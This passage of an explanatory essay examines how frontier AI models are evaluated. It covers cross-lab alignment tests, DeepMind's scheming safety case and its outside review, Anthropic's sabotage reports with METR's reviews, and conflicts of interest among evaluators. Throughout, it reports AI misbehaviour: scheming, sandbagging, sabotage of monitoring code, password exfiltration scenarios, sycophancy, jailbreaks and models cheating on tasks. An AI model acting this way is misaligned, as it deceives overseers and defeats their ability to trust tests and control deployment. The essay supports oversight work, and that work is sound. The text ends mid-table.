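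The outside testers of Google DeepMind's Gemini were free to choose their methods, but the company's experts rated how severe the findings were and wrote the internal reports. More outside testers would have widened the search for problems, but the company would still have decided which ones mattered.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results in August.

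OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming in tests for it.

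Anthropic found o3 the best behaved of OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including requests for detailed drug-making instructions. Neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

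In the exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but each company still wrote its own tests and interpreted the results. The exchange did reverse the usual incentive, since a developer has more reason to find fault with a competitor's model than with its own. OpenAI doesn't seem to have acted on that incentive. After allowing for mistakes by its automatic grader in one jailbreak test, it reported that Claude had done about as well as o3.

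The benefit came mostly from having a second lab frame the questions. Anthropic's tests covered subjects such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI said these helped check its models beyond the areas it normally prioritised. In the simple model of an assessment, this raises c, the share of possible problems that the questions cover.

The scores were less useful for ranking the models. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had broken OpenAI's own models. Claude resisted them well, but OpenAI said it expected Claude to have an advantage because the testers had never looked for Claude's weaknesses. An attack that works on one model can be a poor test of another, even when both receive the same words.

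OpenAI also said it was exploring what the models might try to do, not carrying out full threat modelling or estimating how often they would misbehave in real use. The exchange could not reveal a danger that neither company had thought to test for. The companies could have further separated choosing the tests from judging the results by having OpenAI score the transcripts from Anthropic's tests and Anthropic score those from OpenAI's. Any difference between the two companies' scores for the same transcripts would then have come from the judges.

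### Secret and specialist knowledge

Developers can reply that outsiders can't help write every threat model, because some threat models depend on dangerous or classified information. This objection is strong in biology. OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking scheme, vetted all its participants, and based each task on a different process and agent so that nobody would learn how to make a particular weapon. It also kept the study small, partly because every repeat would expose more people to dangerous information. The larger study that Marcus wanted would also have exposed more people.

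Suitable people are also scarce. The Forum notes that few combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity. Walsh adds that paying nonprofits or universities to run the trials would reduce the conflict of interest but wouldn't by itself give them access to unreleased or modified models, such as the one OpenAI's biologists used.

Secrecy can justify limiting who sees the questions, but it doesn't justify leaving the developer to both choose the questions and judge the answers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024, and gives the company, which lacks the secret knowledge, only high-level results and guidance. In its biological tests, Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results from the public but says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

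Thresholds are often safer to publish than tasks. Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8 and 5 times the control group's score don't help anyone make a weapon, but they let readers see that the higher one was impossible to meet. The control group scored 25%, so meeting it would have required a score of 125%.

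## Safety cases written by the developer

A red-team score alone doesn't show that a model is safe to use. Someone has to argue from the score to that conclusion, and some developers now write out that argument as a safety case.

### How the argument fits together

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a model can't cause severe harm when a company's own staff use it. The developer splits this into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps splitting them until each rests on evidence such as a test result. The developer also lists the objections that could defeat a claim, which safety engineers call *defeaters*, and tries to answer them.

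Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It is about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. In outline, they argued as follows:

- **Top claim:** Gemini could not cause severe harm in use inside the company, even if it were misaligned.
- **What harm requires:** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
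- **What Gemini lacks:** It doesn't have that level of stealth, or it doesn't have enough situational awareness.
- **Evidence:** Gemini did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. For what harm requires, DeepMind cited published research and its own threat modelling.

A company can use a case like this to make its own decisions, to let outsiders check its reasoning, or to explain a risk to regulators. It makes sense for the company to write the case, because it has the information. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases for a similar reason after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that each operator be required to show the regulator that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform. This put the burden of proof on the operator. But Cullen left the judging to the regulator,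 and an AI developer that writes a case for its own use may have nobody else to convince.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that having to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. She wants people to try to show that it is unsafe instead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar worry about AI researchers. Cullen and Leveson can both be right, since a regulator could make a company supply all the evidence and still require it to search for ways the system might fail.

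### The Nimrod

Leveson's worry fits what happened to the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, had led the official review, published in 2009.

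Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. During this work, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

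His review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The one the team produced was "riddled with errors" and missed the main dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork. A good record is real evidence, but it is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a fleet flies for 30 years without a particular kind of accident, the chance of one in any given year could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

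BAE deliberately did not warn the ministry how extensive the dangers were, according to the defence news site Bruxelles2 (2009). QinetiQ, which was supposed to judge the case independently, supported BAE's work without having read its reports.

Formal independence was also a poor guide to the quality of the official review. Haddon-Cave worked on the ministry's premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the review's conclusions and its naming of the people at fault left no doubt that it was independent.

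The loss of the Nimrod shows that a confident author and an adviser who doesn't read the work can produce a safety case that reassures everyone and is wrong. It doesn't show that safety cases do more harm than good, since Haddon-Cave thought a proper one would have saved the aircraft.

### Six outsiders and DeepMind's case

DeepMind published its argument and tests, which allowed a group with no special access to examine them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in all. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

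The reviewers immediately had trouble with the top claim because DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm". A separate DeepMind paper had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers replied that a company has to say what its own case covers. They adopted a working definition of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

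It was also unclear where the model would run. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use. The top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, although most of the paper was about scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood the broad wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

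The reviewers listed their own routes to harm before comparing them with DeepMind's. In one, an engineer lets an AI coding agent change the settings of a live system. A colleague approves the change without noticing the risk, and ordinary traffic later brings down Google Cloud for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. In another, a researcher gives an agent a test environment with a powerful account and open internet access, and the agent copies passwords to an outside machine. Barrett and colleagues thought stealth and situational awareness would help in both scenarios but weren't necessary in either.

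Other routes take longer. A model that helps write DeepMind's monitoring software might weaken it slightly, and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. They based their ratings on group discussion, not measurement. The coding accident wouldn't involve scheming, and it counts against the top claim as DeepMind worded it but not against the narrower argument in the text.

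### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind based its claim about stealth on a comparison with people. It argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. In its diagram, DeepMind made a stronger claim: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as support, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

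They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody in either company was hiding anything, but in each case a single change got past the ordinary controls.

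Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion minimum for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage does qualify as severe harm, and one case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The outage is weaker evidence about scheming, because an accident doesn't show that an AI could deliberately get a harmful change approved. But if reviewers can miss a disastrous change that nobody has disguised, a model may not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to get one past them.

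The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires both abilities. A model with little situational awareness might find everything it needs in its instructions, and one with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that Gemini lacks both abilities, not just one.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this premise. The chance that both parts of DeepMind's argument are correct is

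t × (1 − m)

where t is the chance that severe harm really requires both abilities, and m is the chance that Gemini has both despite its poor results. Suppose t is 0.9 and there is a 20% chance that the tests are wrong about each ability (invented numbers). If the two errors are independent, m is 0.04 and the argument holds with a probability of about 86%. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, would probably do so on both sets. If the errors always occurred together, m would be 0.2 and the figure would fall to 72%. Even perfect tests couldn't raise it above 90%, because testing Gemini's abilities can't show what severe harm requires. (If the argument fails, the model may still be safe, but the case hasn't shown it.)

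### What the tests showed

Nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation and chose not to act.

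The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. One required the model to tamper with something and cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitor. A third test required the model to steer people towards bad decisions, and current models did this undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth, but the result is not reassuring about human oversight.

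The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model without the tools, memory and access to internal systems that staff might give it. The reviewers also found no measures against sandbagging.

Some of these faults came from how DeepMind framed the case and others from how it judged the evidence.

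| Fault | Where it arose |
|---|---|
| No clear definition of severe harm or internal deployment | Framing |
| Top claim broader than the argument | Framing |
| Tests mostly of the model without its tools and memory | Framing |
| Nine awareness tests built on the same problem | Framing |
| Pass marks that DeepMind called "somewhat arbitrary" | Framing if set before testing, judging if set afterwards |
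| Comparison with human employees treated as established | Judging |
| Poor test results taken to show inability in real use | Judging |
| Known objections accepted without estimating the remaining risk | Judging |

Someone could have caught the judging faults just by checking DeepMind's reasoning, but to find the framing faults, the reviewers had to ask what the case should have covered. They did this by writing their own definition of harm, description of the system and list of dangers.

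The review took four person-months, but many of the final criticisms were already in the reviewers' combined notes from the first step, when each read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more.

### In DeepMind's defence

Barrett and colleagues praised the case as unusually explicit. DeepMind had avoided the harder problem of proving that Gemini was aligned, presented its argument clearly and released its tests for others to use. DeepMind had itself raised about half of the objections on the reviewers' list, including sandbagging, noisy comparisons with humans and the risk that commercial pressure would weaken oversight. Most of DeepMind's objections concerned the tests or the strength of human oversight. The outside reviewers added more objections about the scope of the claim and the system around the model, as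 one would expect if people who frame a question have trouble seeing what they left out.

Before the review began, Phuong clarified what DeepMind meant by the top claim, and the company later had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review doesn't record any reply to the criticisms.

DeepMind could reasonably object to the reviewers' standard. They judged the case as if it had supported a decision to deploy Gemini, although they couldn't tell whether it had. DeepMind cited the case in the model's documentation, but may have meant it as exploratory research. In a research paper, missing definitions would still be a problem, but a missing hazard log would matter much less. The reviewers also chose their own standard, applied it themselves and set out to find fault, so they too framed the question and judged the answer. Their verdict is a useful counterweight to DeepMind's case, but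 it is biased in the opposite direction.

The review also came too late to affect how DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro. It appeared about a year after DeepMind's safety case, which DeepMind had expected to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic gave its reviewers much more information. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as quietly spoiling safety research or planting a hidden weakness in code for a future model to use.

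The Anthropic employees who wrote the assessment called it a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that Anthropic was arguing it had reached a predetermined level of risk. They wanted to describe the risk as they saw it. This partly answers Leveson, since people who ask how large a risk is have less of a conclusion to defend than people who have to show that it is small. But they still worked for the company whose model they assessed.

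METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot. The internal team had access to all the information the authors had, checked their facts and reanalysed many of the results. Bowman writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting and the two reviews together with substantial changes to their threat models and with changes to how Anthropic trains its models, so it is hard to say how much the internal team contributed.

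An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, including some new ones.

The most important correction came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it hadn't trained Opus 4 in ways that would make the model's written reasoning misleading. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading that reasoning, and a model penalized in training for writing down bad intentions may learn not to write them down. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised the report. METR couldn't have found the error by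 reading the draft more carefully, because Anthropic hadn't known about it either.

METR depended heavily on Anthropic's answers. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the official responses, a good way to catch mistakes, but managed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models supported the argument that Opus 4 was similar to earlier ones, but METR couldn't verify them.

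### The second report

The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published it on 10 February 2026, a few days after the model's system card, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). METR began its official review the next day and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later.

| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's official review began | August 2025, about three months after release | February 2026, after release |
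| Effect of the review on the report | Correction about training, and fewer issues overall | Two significant and six minor issues resolved |
| METR's main remaining doubt | Whether the model could hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Checked for confidential information; made no changes | Could veto the review; METR reworded one minor issue |

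METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised that Anthropic's tests were artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would show little. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities beyond the survey of 16 employees, which METR also criticised in its review of the section on automated research. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

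METR also found a missing assumption. In the 2025 report, Anthropic said that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out in 2026, and METR wanted it restored. An outsider reviewing the developer's own argument can therefore find some framing faults, especially with an earlier version to compare.

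Much of the checking took place in private. METR asked about more than two dozen points and dropped or downgraded several criticisms because of the answers. For example, Anthropic had reported, without giving the score, that one sabotage test didn't bring out the model's full ability. METR objected, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic told it privately that the score was low. Anthropic then added information to its revised report, and METR left the point out of its updated review.

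In another private answer to METR, Anthropic disclosed that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, but slightly raised its expectation that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

METR had some evidence of its own. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. It thought such behaviour was in tension with Anthropic's account of how well its training had worked.

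METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This resembles the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", though METR stated its reasoning openly and still looked for faults. Weeks of public use are decent evidence against common problems, but much weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden sabotage inside Anthropic. This evidence also isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

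### Testing the reviewers

These reviews show that outsiders can find real faults, but not how many they miss. To measure that, someone would have to plant known errors in a safety case and count how many the reviewers found. Medical journals have tried this with research papers. In a 2008 experiment, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into a paper, and peer reviewers found fewer than three of them on average. Safety reviewers may do better, because they spend far longer on a review than most peer reviewers and can often ask questions.

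Anthropic ran a related test of human and AI auditors by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking them to find it. They found it, and Anthropic cited the result in its 2025 report as support for its alignment testing. METR wasn't surprised, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought the result was weak evidence that the same auditors would catch a rarer or more sophisticated problem.

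## How independent outside AI evaluators are

METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk carried weight because METR doesn't work for Anthropic. METR also takes no money from AI companies, but it wasn't fully independent. As late as October 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's work that Anthropic had the right to block.

A developer can influence an outside evaluator by choosing it, paying it, deciding what it examines, controlling what it sees, or limiting what it publishes. Evaluators may also share friends, donors or beliefs with the people they assess. In the simple model of an assessment, narrowing the scope lowers c, the share of problems the questions cover, and limiting access lowers d, the chance that a test reveals them. If the developer limits publication, the public might never hear about a problem the evaluator found, even if the evaluator is perfectly candid.

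### Who chooses METR and who pays it

While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, it invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Nobody assigned METR to the job, and Anthropic had no obligation to invite it back.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. The supporters listed on its website include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for, so free tokens amount to free use of their models.

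In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that the free tokens METR gets from AI companies undermine its claim to financial independence. Gyges says tokens are the companies' main product and METR's supply may be worth millions of dollars. METR confirms that it receives them but doesn't put a value on them. Free tokens for testing seem harmless, since nobody can test a model without running it, and an inspector doesn't normally pay to enter a factory. The tokens METR uses for its own research and engineering are harder to defend, because it would otherwise have to buy them.

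Gyges also traces money from Anthropic's investors to METR. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and it later funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof.

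METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round. METR's published rule on donations covers company employees but doesn't mention investors. So Gyges is right that some of METR's money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic, even if the suspicion about RAND is wrong. The list includes neither Coefficient nor RAND, but it is incomplete.

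It is less clear which way such money would push METR. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer a mild report. But many of METR's donors support it because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they might be more disappointed if METR found nothing wrong. METR also has many donors, so it could lose one more easily than an auditor could lose its only client.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. Donations are unpredictable and too small to support the number of evaluations now needed, according to a proposal published by Tech Policy Press. Under the proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would weaken the link between a company's payments and the verdict it receives.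 But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so evaluators would still depend on the industry unless someone else decided who got the money.

### What evaluators may see and ask

For most of 2026, METR relied heavily on documents and answers that Anthropic chose to give it. METR based its October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

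Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started a different arrangement, giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). People call such outsiders *embedded evaluators*. They can look for evidence the company wouldn't have thought to send and notice when an official answer doesn't match what staff are doing.

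Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. It has also brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its business customers. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner, but unlike METR, it has a commercial interest in Claude's success.

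Even with better access, an outside evaluator may not get to choose the questions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through the November assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR publicly disclosed the change, but the check mattered because a company that says it puts safety first can support that claim by showing where its computing power goes.

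OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR can decide what to look for in it. Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including one that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers.

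The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than evaluation. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training.

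An evaluator who only checks a developer's claims also adopts the developer's framing. Cotra of METR, again giving a personal view, thinks "verifying" is premature for this reason. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company covers all the important questions. Cotra wants outsiders to act more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them.

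### From a veto to redactions

METR has worked under several different publishing rules within a single year.

| METR's work | The company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of two Anthropic reports, March and May 2026 | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Study of four companies, May 2026 | Could redact its own information or leave silently, but not veto the report | Some details that METR considered minor |
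| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

In the spring, METR explained that Anthropic's control existed mainly to protect sensitive information. The company also had a general veto because the two sides were still piloting the process, and METR hoped to remove it. Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so if the company had blocked it, outsiders could have noticed that it never appeared.

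A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it. Reviewers who know that the company can block their work have a reason to soften it, and readers can't see the criticisms they left out. In this case the effect can't have been overwhelming, since METR judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the company's conclusion. The October reviewers made small changes to wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of the conclusions changed.

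METR had more freedom in its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in that the companies had no right to approve the public report. But it had less freedom to report who took part, because any company could have withdrawn at any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

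By November, Anthropic could no longer veto the work, yet it removed far more than before. It told METR it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. There was more to remove because METR had been studying internal data and had learned many more secrets than it could have from a draft report. Deeper access improves the evaluator's answer but may mean the public sees less of the evidence for it.

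METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

This is quite different from what Cotra had recommended six weeks earlier. Cotra argued that if evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can judge their work, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra accepted that some redaction was unavoidable. But when an evaluator can't publish most of its best evidence, readers have to decide whether to trust it, and its personal and financial ties matter more.

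### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

METR has disclosed some of these ties. In a statement that Gyges quotes, it wrote that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also said it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under that standard. METR's sentence confirms that the ties exist, but not that the people with the closest ties wrote the reviews. An outsider would need to know each reviewer's ties to determine whether they did.

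METR did give one such detail for the November assessment. A team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. This is a sensible precaution, but a reviewer of finished work may not notice a question that somebody chose not to ask.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the study of four companies, acknowledges that the need to stay on good terms with the companies affected the work. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

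METR stands by those conclusions, and any careful author cuts weak claims. But readers can't tell whether METR cut flattering claims by the same standard. In November, METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's account is better evidence for the critics' case than a chart of who once worked with whom, because it describes what happened in a particular report.

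Gyges also objects that METR is too small. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges jokes that too few people at METR work on evaluations to start a poker game. That is an exaggeration, since METR lists 25 technical staff and has sent six people to Anthropic. But the November assessment took about two and a half full-time staff, and a team that size can study only a small part of a company as large as Anthropic.

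The other objection is that METR has no power over Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended embedded evaluators by comparing where they would sit to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Gyges replies that the comparison is badly misleading, because bank supervisors have the law behind them and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR can publish its findings, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has given up its veto over the embedded team's conclusions. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

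### The standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. In November 2026 the Forum published an open letter calling on companies to use embedded evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies ties between the AI industry and academic research, looked into whether the Forum's members met that description.

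*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the Forum's members. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between all of them. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, had worked at OpenAI and at a charity that funds AI safety, and had co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if an oil company's investors had funded the groups that inspected it.

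Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing the full details of a possible conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suspects that many people would trust the assessment less.

The oil comparison is fair about trust, but it overlooks how few people know how to test a frontier model for deception. Many of them learned at an AI company or with money from the same charities. Excluding everyone with those ties would leave evaluators who were more independent but possibly less able to find anything. Bak-Coleman says the criticism is of this structure, not anyone's motives.

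People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to *AEF-1*, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its rules on independence include these:

- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.
- It must disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer owns in it.
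- It must answer a checklist, which includes whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), published five days after his first article, Bak-Coleman called the standard full of loopholes, starting with the word "simultaneously" in the question about employment. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

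METR's November assessment shows the gap. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic. But it publicly disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the same report, which AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts seems to require anyway. So Bak-Coleman's complaint is right about the checklist but weaker as a criticism of the whole standard.

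In a second, more troubling example, an economist who had left OpenAI for METR helped with the study of four companies, including OpenAI. Bak-Coleman reports that the study's checklist omits this recent employment. The economist had written publicly about the move, but readers of a report shouldn't have to look up the career of everyone who worked on it. A checklist is useful partly because it stops evaluators from deciding for themselves which ties are worth mentioning.

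Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now assess OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the work. American heart associations are stricter about their medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could copy this by letting staff with ties explain how a company works while others write the verdict.

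Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it can't remove evaluators' fear of losing future access. Adding a question would easily fix the first problem, but no disclosure form can fix the second, because companies would still choose which evaluators to invite back.

The Forum's members have also recreated the overlap they exist to reduce, because they both wrote the standard of independence and fill in the checklist that shows whether they have met it. Bak-Coleman notes that about a third of the standard's 39 references are to the members' own work, and that the standard appears to ignore the large body of research on conflicts of interest in other fields.

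### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an entirely independent evaluator could change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to find out what happens after outsiders report a problem. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, with 1,120 findings about frontier models.

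| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, March 2023 to August 2026 | 1,120 |
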